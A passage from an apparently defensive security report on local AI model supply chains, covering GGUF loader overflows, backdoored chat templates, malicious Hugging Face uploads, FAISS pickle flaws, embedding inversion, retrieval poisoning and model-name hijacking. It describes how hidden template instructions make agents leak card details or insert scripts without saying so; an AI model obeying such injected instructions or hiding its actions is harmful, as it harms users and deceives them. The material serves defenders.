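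Computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits. Eight bits can hold values from 0 to 255. If a program adds 200 and 100 in eight bits, 300 doesn't fit, so the computer subtracts 256 and stores 44. This is called an integer overflow. A loader that used this sum to reserve space for a 200-byte array and a 100-byte array would reserve 44 bytes but write 300, and the last 256 would overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

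llama.cpp is written in C and C++, which don't automatically prevent this. The program usually crashes, but an attacker who controls the extra bytes may be able to overwrite an address that the program uses to find its next instruction, and so make it run the attacker's code.

Modern loaders mostly use 64-bit numbers, which go up to about 18 quintillion. No real model comes near that limit, but an attacker can write an enormous size into a small file.

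### The flaws of 2024

In January 2024, researchers at the data company Databricks reported six flaws in GGML, the library that llama.cpp uses to read GGUF files. Archibald describes them in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*.

One bug involved the number of metadata entries. The loader needed 48 bytes of memory for each entry, so it multiplied the number in the header by 48. The header of Archibald's test file gave the number as about 384 quadrillion. The product was slightly too big for 64 bits, so it wrapped around to 224, and the loader reserved only that many bytes. The fifth entry ran past the end of that memory. The file held only 1,280 entries, so the loader soon reached the end of the file and stopped with an error, but by then it had overwritten neighbouring memory.

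Three of the other flaws came from similar multiplications, involving the number of arrays or the length of a list. A fifth came from adding one to the length of a piece of text. If the length is already the largest number that fits, the result is zero, just as 255 + 1 gives 0 in eight bits. In the sixth, the loader used a code from the file to look up a size without checking that the code was valid.

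The developers merged fixes six days after receiving the report. Cisco Talos also found at least one of the flaws, the unchecked number of arrays, and published it in February as *llama.cpp GGUF library header.n_tensors heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024), with a severity rating of 8.8 out of 10. That flaw probably wasn't hard to find, since two teams found it within weeks of each other.

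### Three more overflows in llama.cpp

The next flaw closely resembled the example of 200 and 100. According to the advisory *GHSA-vgg9-87g3-85w8*, the loader added up the sizes of all the arrays listed in the tensor table, and the running total could overflow. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) gives a publication date of 10 July 2025 and a severity of 8.9.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says the fix "overlooked some areas" of the same file. A malicious model could still make the loader reserve too little memory and write at least 528 bytes past the end of it. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, places this overflow in the calculation of the total memory to reserve.

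That calculation adds space for the loader's own records to the total size of the arrays. Suppose sizes are stored in eight bits and the arrays total 250 bytes. This fits, so it passes a check on the array total. If the loader's records need another 20 bytes, the sum is 270, which is too large for eight bits, so the computer stores it as 14.

The third flaw, CVE-2026-33298, was in the function that calculates the size of a single array from its dimensions. If the size were stored in eight bits, an array of 20 rows and 13 columns, with one byte per number, would appear to need 4 bytes instead of 260. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), the actual function could return 4 megabytes for an array that needed exabytes (billions of gigabytes). A check that relies on this function would approve the array.

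CVE-2026-33298 appeared on 24 March 2026, 12 days after CVE-2026-27940, but was fixed in an earlier release, b7824 rather than b8146. Its llama.cpp advisory, *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026, GHSA-96jg-mvhq-q7q7), lists only versions before b7437 as affected but gives b7824 as the fixed version. Anyone using b8146 or later has both fixes. Other programs often include their own copy of the GGUF reader, though, and updating llama.cpp doesn't update those copies.

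CISA's assessment, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), lists a working demonstration of that flaw but no real attacks.

### The advisory of May 2026

On 15 May 2026, somebody using a numbered email address posted six further flaws to a public security mailing list. The most serious flaw in oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026) is in how the loader calculates padding. A file can specify the multiple at which its weights start, and the loader sets no upper limit. On a 32-bit computer, a huge value makes the calculation overflow, so the loader may read from the wrong place. The advisory rates this flaw as critical, which seems too high, since few people run language models on 32-bit computers.

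Most of the other flaws would be more likely to crash a program than to let an attacker control it. The C++ reader accepts strings of up to a gigabyte and lists of up to about a billion items, which could exhaust memory. The Python reader doesn't limit the number of dimensions in an array, so a malicious file can make it try to read about 32 gigabytes. This matters to defenders because tools for inspecting and converting GGUF files use the Python reader.

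The author found and published the flaws on the same day, so the developers had no time to prepare fixes. They don't appear to have replied publicly. Without a reply or independent confirmation, the list is best treated as plausible bug reports.

### The Ollama memory leak

Ollama, another popular program for running models locally, had a flaw in versions before 0.17.1 that let an attacker read memory rather than overwrite it (NVD, *CVE-2026-7482*).

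Ollama can convert an uploaded GGUF file to a different precision. An attacker could upload a file whose tensor table listed far more numbers than the file contained. Ollama used the table without checking it, read past the end of the uploaded data and saved the contents of that memory as weights in the new model. The attacker could then make Ollama send the model to another server. The stolen memory might include access keys, system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to a model) and other users' conversations.

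The attack took three requests and no password, according to *Bleeding Llama* (2026) by the security company Cyera, which estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, dates the fix to 25 February, so when Cyera published its findings on 5 May, users who kept Ollama up to date had been safe from the attack for more than two months.

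Ollama is written largely in Go, which normally stops a program from reading outside an array, but programmers can switch that protection off for speed. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) explains that Ollama's developers had done so in the code behind a very similar flaw, CVE-2026-5757. Jeremy Brown found that flaw with help from AI.

The two identifiers may describe the same mistake. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, first contacted Ollama on 9 February but got no answer, and in April it knew of no fix. It recommended checking the declared number of weights against the actual data. Cyera says the February update does this, so version 0.17.1 may fix both, though the records don't confirm it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-5757* still listed no fixed version in November and listed no known attacks.

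### Fixing one calculation at a time

A loader performs many calculations with numbers from the file, and any of them can overflow. The developers fixed the multiplications in 2024, the running total in 2025 and the calculation of total memory in 2026. Each fix was reasonable but protected only the calculation that somebody had reported. The incomplete fix in 2025 may have helped attackers by showing them which part of the code to examine.

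A better approach would be to run every such calculation through a function that stops with an error if the result doesn't fit. Future programmers would then get the check without having to remember to add it.

Loaders can also check the tables against the file's actual length. Every metadata entry takes up at least 12 bytes, so a one-megabyte file can't contain more than about 83,000 of them, regardless of the count in its header, and its arrays can't be larger than the file itself. These checks would have stopped most of these attacks, including the one on Ollama, because the attacker's file was always far smaller than its declared contents would require.

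### What a chat template does

A language model takes one continuous piece of text as input, so a program uses a chat template to combine the separate messages of a conversation before the model answers.

Suppose the insurer has told its assistant to answer from the policy documents, and an employee asks about flood cover. The template puts the insurer's instruction between markers that open and close the system's turn. It puts the employee's question between similar markers for the user's turn, then adds one that marks the start of the model's reply. Different models use different markers, and using the wrong ones can make the answers worse.

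Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops, because they have to handle complications such as tools and images. The same features also let a template check whether the employee's question contains a certain phrase and, if so, add an instruction that appears to come from the system. The model receives the added instruction, but the employee sees only the original question and the answer.

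A hidden instruction in a chat template uses only features that ordinary templates need, so there is no programming mistake to fix. This differs from CVE-2024-34359, a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, the library that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. The library ran templates without restrictions, so a malicious template could run code on the computer. Its developers fixed the flaw in version 0.2.72.

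### How well hidden instructions work

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights each. They changed fewer than ten lines of each template and did not modify the weights.

In the first test, the models answered 500 factual questions. If a question included the phrase "please answer precisely", the altered template added an instruction to give a plausible but wrong answer. In the second, if the user asked for references, the template added an instruction to include a link chosen by the attacker. The researchers tried a visible link, one hidden in a web-page comment and an encoded one.

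They also used two sets of tasks to test three models as agents, which can take actions such as sending messages or making payments. AgentDojo measures whether an agent carries out an attacker's goal, either alongside the user's or instead of it. Agent Security Bench measures whether the agent uses a tool supplied by the attacker.

| Test | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
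|---|---|---|
| Correct factual answers, 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Visible link, 18 models | 0% | 90% |
| Hidden link, 18 models | 0% | 81% |
| Encoded link, 18 models | 0% | 67% |
| AgentDojo: Mistral-8B | At most 0.8% | 60.9% |
| AgentDojo: GPT-OSS-20B | At most 0.8% | 68.9% |
| AgentDojo: Qwen3-8B | At most 0.8% | 19.2% |
| Agent Security Bench: Mistral-8B | 1.7% | 83.0% |
| Agent Security Bench: GPT-OSS-20B | 17.2% | 33.5% |
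| Agent Security Bench: Qwen3-8B | 6.2% | 15.8% |

The altered template produces the same text as the original unless the trigger phrase appears, so testing can easily miss it, as with other backdoors.

Larger models were usually more vulnerable. With the trigger, the smallest Llama model answered 19.2% of the factual questions correctly, and the largest 0.2%. Qwen3-4B was the main exception, with 67.6% of its answers still correct. Fogel and colleagues think models that follow instructions more faithfully also follow malicious ones more faithfully, but they acknowledge that they haven't proved the cause.

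Some of the wrong answers were subtler than others. One model gave 1881 instead of 1884 as the year Nikola Tesla arrived in the United States, an error few readers would notice. It also gave Sydney as the capital of Australia.

Three of the models ran on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and the other 15 ran only on llama.cpp. With the trigger, accuracy was between 2.0% and 9.8% for each of the three on every program. This is unsurprising, since all four programs gave the model nearly the same text.

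On Agent Security Bench, one defence reduced the attack's success with Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks. Two others made almost no difference. The paper's claim that the attack bypassed every defence tested on agents is therefore slightly exaggerated. These defences look for malicious instructions in web pages, emails and tool descriptions, whereas the template adds its instruction to the system's turn, which the model is trained to trust.

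Fogel and colleagues also tested two complete applications. A shopping agent sent fake card details to the researchers' server in all four runs, then completed the purchase normally. A programming agent added the researchers' script to a web application in all five runs and didn't mention the script in its explanation. The trials were small, but they show that an agent can finish the user's task and still do harm.

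### Checking a template

Instructions hidden in a chat template are easier to find than altered weights because people can read the template. The simplest check is to extract the template from the GGUF file and compare it line by line with the version the model's original developer published.

Fogel and colleagues doubt that this would work across a whole hub, since many people change templates for good reasons, such as correcting mistakes or adding safety instructions. The researchers' own protective templates, combined with a protective system prompt, raised the average refusal rate for malicious requests from about 61% to 73%. A hub that flagged every difference would therefore raise many false alarms, though these matter less to a company with only a few models to check.

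A hub could also examine each distinct template only once. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates. One person spending ten minutes on each template could read them all in about 520 hours, and after that the hub would only need to check new ones.

Automatic scanning could also help. A suspicious template typically checks the user's message for a particular phrase and then adds an instruction to the system's turn. Fogel and colleagues say a simple search for this pattern would have caught their own files, but they accept that an attacker could disguise the pattern.

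The researchers contacted two companies, and neither promised to act. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that the issue wasn't a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, said that users were responsible for deciding which models to trust. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag an altered model that the researchers uploaded.

Llama.cpp accepts a separate template file, so users can read the original developer's template and use it instead of the one in a downloaded GGUF file. The same precaution is worth taking with SafeTensors models, since a stranger's repository may contain an altered template in a separate file.

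### The attacks found in November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Five of them, from the accounts Mir2k and timdedid, contained malicious GGUF models. These five repositories had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

Mir2k uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November, advertised as "uncensored". Each file contained an 11.47-megabyte Windows program after the last array, in a part of the file that loaders don't read. One copy was followed by about half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. The other was compressed, which removed the patterns that scanners use to recognise programs. The extra size wouldn't attract attention, because a model with nine billion weights takes up 4.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight and the program would add about a quarter of one percent.

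The program did nothing while it was stored in the model file. On 26 November, Mir2k changed both chat templates so that the model began every answer with a command for the user to copy. Running the command extracted the program and started it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that the program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and let the attacker control the computer.

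The delay probably helped the attacker, because anyone who inspected the template in the first few days would have found nothing wrong, and the models had time to collect downloads. It also protected early users, whose copies contained the program but not the command to start it.

The account timdedid published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November. If a user's message contained "What is", the chat template added a false system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had demonstrated a similar attack. This one could work only if the model obeyed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

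Mir2k's two models had 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Düzgün calls the downloads "victims" in the title, although the article says Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that nobody knows how many computers were infected. The number could be very small, because a user of Mir2k's models had to copy and run a strange command. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November.

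### How rare they are, and what the scan could miss

The scan covered 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. The rate is therefore

5 / 226,310 ≈ 1 in 45,000.

A team that chose 20 of these repositories at random every month would expect to get a malicious one about once in 190 years. Users don't choose at random, though, and someone looking for a new "uncensored" model from an unknown account faces a much higher risk.

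The scan may also have missed malicious repositories beyond the five it detected. If it caught only half, the real rate would be about 1 in 23,000. Nobody knows what share it caught, because there is no complete list to compare its results with.

The GGUF repositories held 2.56 petabytes of weights. Downloading them all in a day would require a connection of about 237 gigabits per second, so the scan presumably read only the tables and the ends of the files. Such a scan can find a suspicious template or a program after the last array. It would miss a program hidden among the weights, a technique researchers demonstrated in 2021, or weights that someone had altered to give wrong answers. It might also miss a well-disguised template or a file designed to exploit an overflow in a loader.

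KIberblick, citing Hugging Face's documentation, reports that the company's antivirus scan covers only files under two gigabytes, which excludes many language models.

The one-day scan also couldn't find models already deleted or malicious changes made later, and it covered only public repositories on one hub. On 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled the originals, KIberblick found an identical copy of one timdedid model still available from Ollama's public library, with 173 downloads.

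## FAISS indices and the files saved beside them

Most of the published flaws involve a second file that applications save beside the FAISS index. The index itself contains no instructions for the loader to follow and, unlike a GGUF file, no chat template.

### How a search works

The simplest FAISS index is a flat index, a table of embeddings with one row for each passage. A million embeddings of 768 four-byte numbers take up about 3.07 gigabytes.

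When an employee asks a question, FAISS compares the question's embedding with every row. The comparison is often an inner product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the question's was (0.6, 0.8). A passage with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and one with (1, 0) would score 0.6, so FAISS would rank the first passage higher. These embeddings all have a length of 1, as many real ones do, so the highest possible score is 1, which only an identical embedding can reach.

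Searching the million rows takes 768 million multiplications. An ordinary server can do that in under a second, but the work grows with the number of rows. *Protriever* (2025), a study of protein search, explains two common ways to reduce that work.

A partitioned index sorts the embeddings into groups and searches only the groups closest to the question. With N embeddings in K groups, of which FAISS searches P, the number of comparisons is about

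K + P × N / K.

If a million embeddings are split into 1,000 groups, searching ten groups takes about 11,000 comparisons, but it may miss a good passage in the other 990.

A compressed index stores an approximation of each embedding. It cuts the embedding into short pieces and replaces each piece with the position of the most similar entry in a small table. *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026), which searched images of tissue, used pieces of 16 numbers and tables of 256 entries. With these settings, an embedding of 768 numbers takes up 48 bytes instead of 3,072. FAISS also offers graph indices, which link each embedding to similar ones and follow those links during a search (*The Faiss library*, 2024).

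### The companion file

A basic FAISS search returns row numbers and scores, so the application needs a separate record of what each row stands for. The tissue-image study kept a list that matched each row number to an image file name. In document search, the file that holds this record often contains the full text of the passages too.

The companion file affects search results as much as the index does. If someone swapped two of its entries, searches that match either one would return the wrong passage, and a company that checks only the .faiss file's fingerprint would miss the change.

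FAISS reads the index with its own C++ code, while the application, which is usually written in Python, reads the companion file. Many developers save the companion file as a pickle, and loading a pickle can run an attacker's code.

### LangChain's warning

LangChain, a framework for building language-model applications, normally saves an index as index.faiss and its companion as index.pkl. It also has a function that rebuilds both from a single block of bytes, which might come from a database or another computer. That function unpickled the block without restrictions. Protect AI describes an attack in which the victim receives a malicious block as encoded text and passes it to the function.

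The flaw, CVE-2024-5998, became public on 17 September 2024, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-5998* (2024). That record still lists the latest version as affected, but this is out of date. GitLab's *CVE-2024-5998* (2024) lists version 0.2.4 of the langchain-community package as the fix.

LangChain still uses pickle, but it now won't load a pickle file unless the programmer sets allow_dangerous_deserialization to True. The option's blunt name will stop some people from opening a stranger's index without thinking, but setting it doesn't make the file any safer. Programmers must also set it to load indices they saved themselves, so it can easily become a line they copy from one project to the next.

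An application built on a framework can also turn on unsafe loading for its users. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) reports that the FAISS component in Langflow Desktop, a version of the tool that JADEPUFFER broke into, allowed dangerous deserialisation by default. Anyone with an account could upload a malicious pickle, have the component load it and run code with the server program's permissions. IBM rates the flaw, CVE-2026-3357, at 8.8 out of 10 and lists versions 1.6.0 to 1.8.2 as affected. Version 1.8.3 fixes it.

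### How mem0 replaced the pickle

mem0 is a library that gives AI agents a long-term memory. A bug report by edoardottt, in *[Security] Code Execution via unsafe deserialization*, shows that its loader read the index with FAISS and then opened the companion file with pickle. The resulting record, CVE-2026-7597, appeared on 1 May 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-7597* (2026) lists versions up to 1.0.11 as affected and warns that a working attack is public. The fix is in version 2.0.0-b.2, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-7597* (2026).

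The corrected loader first looks for a companion file in JSON, which can't call functions. It still opens older pickles, but with a restricted loader that accepts only basic Python types. It also checks that the row numbers are whole numbers and the identifiers are text.

Saving the companion file as JSON is a better solution than LangChain's option because it removes the danger rather than requiring users to accept it. It's also practical, since the file mostly contains text and numbers, which JSON stores well. Unlike developers of scikit-learn models, developers of document search usually don't have a good reason to use pickle.

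INCIBE's *CVE-2024-14021* (2026) describes the same mistake in LlamaIndex, another framework for document search, where one kind of index unpickled a file from a folder that the user supplied. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15535* (2026) describes it in self-rag, a research project, where the vulnerable file is called index_meta.faiss. A defender who searched a disk for pickles by their usual file extensions would miss this file.

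Severity scores are a poor guide to these flaws. GitLab rates the mem0 flaw 6.3, while OSV rates it 2.1. For the LangChain flaw, GitLab gives 7.8, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1514* (2026) gives 8.4 under one scoring system and 5.2 under another. The 5.2 score is based on the attacker having physical access to the computer, which makes little sense when the file can arrive by email. A company will learn more by checking who can write to the folder that holds its indices.

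### Errors in FAISS's own reader

FAISS's reader has the same weakness as the programs that read GGUF files because it is written in C++ and calculates memory sizes from numbers in the file. The reader itself appears to have no CVE, but the release notes show that FAISS's developers spent much of 2026 repairing it.

FAISS 1.14.0, released on 2 March, added protection against integer and buffer overflows, according to *github facebookresearch/faiss v1.14.0* (2026). *pypi faiss-cpu 1.14.2* lists about 40 further changes that make loading safer.

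*Enable options for leanvec/LVQ data to reside in SSD* (ibhati, 2026) includes a copy of the developers' notes, which explain one of these changes. Some compressed indices record the number of pieces in each embedding twice, once exactly and once rounded up to an even number. FAISS used the rounded number to decide how much memory to reserve, but the exact number to decide how much data to write there. A valid file with 47 pieces records 48 as the rounded number, so the data fits. A malicious file could record 2 instead, and FAISS would then write the data for 47 pieces into space for two.

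That overflow happens during a search, not while the file loads, so a test that only opens the index would miss it. Three of the six affected index types had no checks on these numbers.

Other people have been looking for similar errors. huntr's *facebookresearch / faiss*, a page on a site that pays for bug reports, lists more than 60 reports, most of them from 2026. According to several, an index can name another file on the computer and FAISS will open it, because FAISS lets large indices keep part of their data in a separate file. Others concern pickles in optional tools that come with FAISS. The number of distinct flaws is unclear because the site marks the reports as duplicates, pending, closed or informative, and none as confirmed.

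The security company Aikido has since reported that malformed indices can crash FAISS versions up to 1.14.2 or make them run for a long time. Version 1.14.3 fixes this. Users should install it even without a CVE, but many companies rely on CVEs to decide what to update, so some will probably keep an old version for years.

### Turning embeddings back into text

Newer attacks can often recover a sentence from its embedding, although some companies store embeddings without the original text because they assume that nobody can read a list of 768 numbers. Early attacks recovered only an unordered collection of words, according to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025).

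Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested a method called vec2text. The attacker has a stolen embedding, knows which model made it and can use that model. The attack works by repeated guessing:

1. A language model trained for the purpose, the inverter, turns the stolen embedding into a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker makes an embedding of the guess with the same embedding model the victim used.
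3. A second trained model, the corrector, compares the two embeddings and rewrites the guess.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the embeddings stop getting closer.

The researchers allowed up to five corrections. They tested three embedding models on 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

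| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related requests | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General requests | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| The same requests, reworded | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of program code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

Many of the failed guesses were still close to the original. On a measure of how similar two texts are in context, where 100 is a perfect match, every kind of prose averaged above 87. But a guess with the wrong name or sum of money can still score high, and the researchers didn't measure names and numbers separately, so the scores don't show whether the attack recovered the sensitive part.

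The 47.4% result comes from requests that contained words such as "symptom" or "hospital", not from medical records. Many of these requests probably had a predictable form, which would make them easier to guess. The Wikipedia result is a better guide to the risk for an insurer's policy documents, but it may also overstate the attacker's success, because a real index usually holds passages of several hundred characters. On the other hand, the researchers used a version of the attack that needs fairly little compute. They note that vec2text's inventors recovered 92% of 32-token texts in their strongest test.

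Training the inverter and corrector for OpenAI's embedding model took about 62 hours on five GPUs. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $310, plus the fees for embedding the training text. The attacker pays this once and can then use the trained models on any index made with the same embedding model.

Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes one called Zero2Text, in which an ordinary language model suggests sentences and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. According to the paper, every attack it surveyed needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Keeping the embedding model secret would help, but few companies can do so, since most use a public model or a commercial service that anyone can sign up for.

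*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) lists two other defences. One adds random noise to the embeddings, which is also likely to make searches less accurate. The other multiplies every embedding by a secret number, but if the original embeddings all had a length of 1, an attacker could undo this by scaling them back to that length. Compression may also make recovery harder because it discards some information, but Elaasar and Lopes tested only complete embeddings.

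For most companies, inversion is the smaller worry, because a thief who copies the whole folder usually gets the companion file too and can read the passages directly. Inversion matters when the text is stored more securely than the embeddings, or when a company has deleted the text and believes the information is gone. In either case, the embeddings need the same protection as the documents they came from.

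### Planted passages

Someone who can add to an index can choose what the assistant reads. In the best-known experiment, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues chose questions in advance and added five false texts for each one to collections of millions of passages. Part of each text resembled the question, so that the search would return it, and another part supported a wrong answer. The language models gave that answer about 90% of the time.

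Five texts in a million are hard to find by inspection. A reviewer who read 10,000 passages chosen at random would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any of them. The attack depends on predicting what people will ask, but that isn't difficult at an insurer, where employees presumably ask about flood cover every week.

These attackers only needed to add documents. In many companies, any employee who can save a file to a shared folder can do that, because a program regularly adds the folder's new files to the index.

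An attacker who can write to the index file has an easier job. FAISS doesn't check that an embedding belongs to its passage, so the attacker can give a false passage the exact embedding of a likely question. The passage will then score 1 whenever somebody asks that question in the same words, and no honest passage can score higher. If the index uses inner products and the application doesn't normalize the embeddings, a very long embedding can rank highly in many unrelated searches. An embedding of length 10 needs only a tenth of the cosine similarity to get the same score as one of length 1.

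Defenders can detect this tampering by recomputing the embeddings from the passages and comparing them with the stored ones, allowing for small rounding differences. At 100 passages a second, checking a million takes just under three hours. The check works best on an uncompressed index. It won't find a false passage with an embedding that matches its text, so the company must also compare the passages with the original documents and check who added each document.

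### Documents that lose their permissions

An insurer's shared drive may let everyone read the policy documents, only the claims team read medical reports, and only the directors read redundancy plans. The program that builds the index needs to read all of them, so it usually has an account with wide access. Once it has put the passages into one index, the original permissions no longer apply, because FAISS does not distinguish between users and searches every row whoever runs the query.

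An employee could then ask whether the company plans to close an office and receive an accurate summary of the directors' plans. Nobody has broken in, and the employee may not realise that the answer was confidential.

The safest arrangement is a separate index for each group of readers, each with its own file permissions. This becomes awkward when many groups overlap. The usual alternative is to record in the companion file who may read each passage and have the application filter the results.

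The application should filter during the search and not afterwards. Suppose that an employee may read 5% of the passages and that these are spread evenly through the collection. If FAISS finds the ten best matches and the application then removes the forbidden ones, the chance that nothing is left is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

The assistant would seem useless, and somebody might be tempted to loosen the filter. FAISS can restrict many kinds of search to chosen rows, but the application has to specify them.

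The filter also needs current permissions. If the company removes an employee from the claims team on Monday but doesn't rebuild the index until Friday, the recorded permissions are wrong for four days. Checking the permitted passages against the original system before they reach the language model avoids this but slows the answer. Deleted documents cause a similar problem, since their passages remain in the index until somebody removes them.

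Filters in the application cannot stop someone who reads the files directly or reaches a vector database server that the company left open to the internet.

### Whether an index is cheap to replace

ENCFORGE searches for .faiss files, but a company that still has its documents can cheaply rebuild an index that has been encrypted. Embedding a million passages of 200 tokens each with a commercial service would cost $4, at an assumed price of two cents per million tokens.

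The new index will match the old one only if the company uses the same embedding model and splits the documents the same way. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, and may not have the same number of values. In the inversion study, OpenAI's model produces 1,536 values per text and Mistral's produces 1,024.

Losing the embedding model therefore makes an intact index useless, because the application can no longer make matching embeddings of new questions. This could happen if a commercial service retires a model, or if ransomware encrypts the only copy of one that the company trained itself. If the company still has the text, it can embed everything again with another model.

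Losing the documents is much worse. The companion file may contain all the passages, but it is usually in the same folder as the index, and ENCFORGE also searches for .pkl files. Inverting the embeddings would be a poor substitute, because the best result for Wikipedia passages was 14.4%, and that was for very short texts.

Some indices never had source documents. An agent's memory in mem0, for example, may consist of facts drawn from conversations that nobody kept. The index and its companion file are then the only copy of those facts, and the company should back them up together, because a companion file saved on a different day from the index may match row numbers to the wrong passages.

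Rebuilding the index also replaces false embeddings with correct ones and removes passages that an attacker added only to the index. But if the attacker put a false document in the shared folder, the program will index it again.

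## Look-alike names, abandoned accounts and malicious uploads on public hubs

A company can load an attacker's model without anyone breaking into its systems, a public hub or the original developer's account. When an engineer requests a model by name, the hub delivers whatever files are stored under that name. The attack works because the engineer has the wrong name, because the right name now belongs to a stranger, or because the owner has changed the files.

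A model's name on Hugging Face combines the name of the account that published it with the model's own name, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1, an invented example from *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025). No two accounts can have the same name at the same time. Programs usually download the newest version of a model by name alone, so the name identifies a place on the hub rather than a particular set of weights.

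| Method | What the attacker does | The user's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | Registers a name that resembles a well-known one | Choosing a different model from the intended one |
| Namespace reuse | Registers an account name that its owner has given up | Trusting a name that has a new owner |
| Later change | Publishes a harmless model, then alters it | Assuming that the model is still the one they checked |

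### Names that look right

Typosquatting is an old attack on users of software packages. A programmer who mistypes one letter of a package's name may install an attacker's package instead. *TypoSmart* (2025), a study of such packages, includes the Hugging Face name qooqle-bert/bert-base-uncased, which replaces both g's in "google" with q's. Only the account name needs a misspelling, because different accounts can publish models with the same name. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* warns that attackers may also register a known organisation's exact name, which is possible if the organisation has never opened an account.

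People often copy a model's name from a search page instead of typing it, so a convincing page can matter more than a similar spelling. In May 2026, HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and delivered an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and similar secrets. "Open-OSS" sounds like an account OpenAI might use for open-source work, though it is an unlikely typo for "openai". The attacker had also copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word.

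According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, the repository showed more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours and was among the top trending repositories on the hub. HiddenLayer thought these figures were almost certainly inflated. A user who chooses the more popular of two similar repositories could easily pick the fake.

Software that looks for suspicious names works less well for models than for packages. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how developers name models, found that small variations are a normal part of how models are named. For example, llama-3.2-1b and llama-3.2-3b differ by one character because one model has about a billion weights and the other about three billion. The fake Google account differs from the real one by two characters. A detector that only counted changed characters would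 rate the harmless pair as more suspicious than the fake.

### Accounts that change hands

When somebody deletes a Hugging Face account, its name becomes available again. Anyone can register it, create a model with the same name as an old one, and wait for programs that still use that name to download the new model. Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, call this namespace reuse. Zhao and colleagues had already listed it in 2024, as "AI Jacking", among the ways to exploit a respected organisation's reputation.

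If the owner deletes the account, programs that use its models get a 404 ("not found") error. An engineer will probably notice and look for a replacement. The danger is greatest for copies of the program that nobody maintains, because these will start working again, with the attacker's model, as soon as the attacker registers the account's old name.

A transfer is harder to notice. Suppose that a larger company buys the lab whose model the insurer uses:

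1. The lab moves the model to the larger company's account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the insurer's software keeps working.
2. The lab deletes its old account, which seems to have no further use. The redirect continues.
3. An attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model under the old model name.
4. The redirect stops, because the old name now leads to a real repository. The insurer's software downloads the attacker's model the next time it asks for the old name.

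SC Media notes that the attack need not cause any downtime that would make someone suspicious. The redirect keeps software from breaking when a model moves, but it also leaves the insurer with no reason to update the name. The insurer could protect itself by requesting one exact version by its fingerprint, because the attacker's repository would not contain that version.

### The demonstrations against Google and Microsoft

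Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud services that let customers choose a Hugging Face model from a catalogue and run it on rented machines.

Google's Vertex AI put a green check mark beside models it had verified could run there. The researchers searched the verified models for ones whose authors no longer had a Hugging Face account. They found several, registered one of the missing accounts and created a model with the old name that contained a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to a container with limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud.

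The check mark was accurate when Google awarded it, since the model ran on Vertex AI. But the check mark applied to that model, and Google kept showing it beside the model's name after anyone could claim that name.

The researchers then did the same with Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Their model again opened a reverse shell, this time with the permissions of the Azure endpoint (the service that answers requests to the model). They describe this as a first foothold in the customer's Azure environment. The damage an attacker could do from there would depend on the permissions the customer had given the endpoint. The researchers removed the malicious code from both models afterwards.

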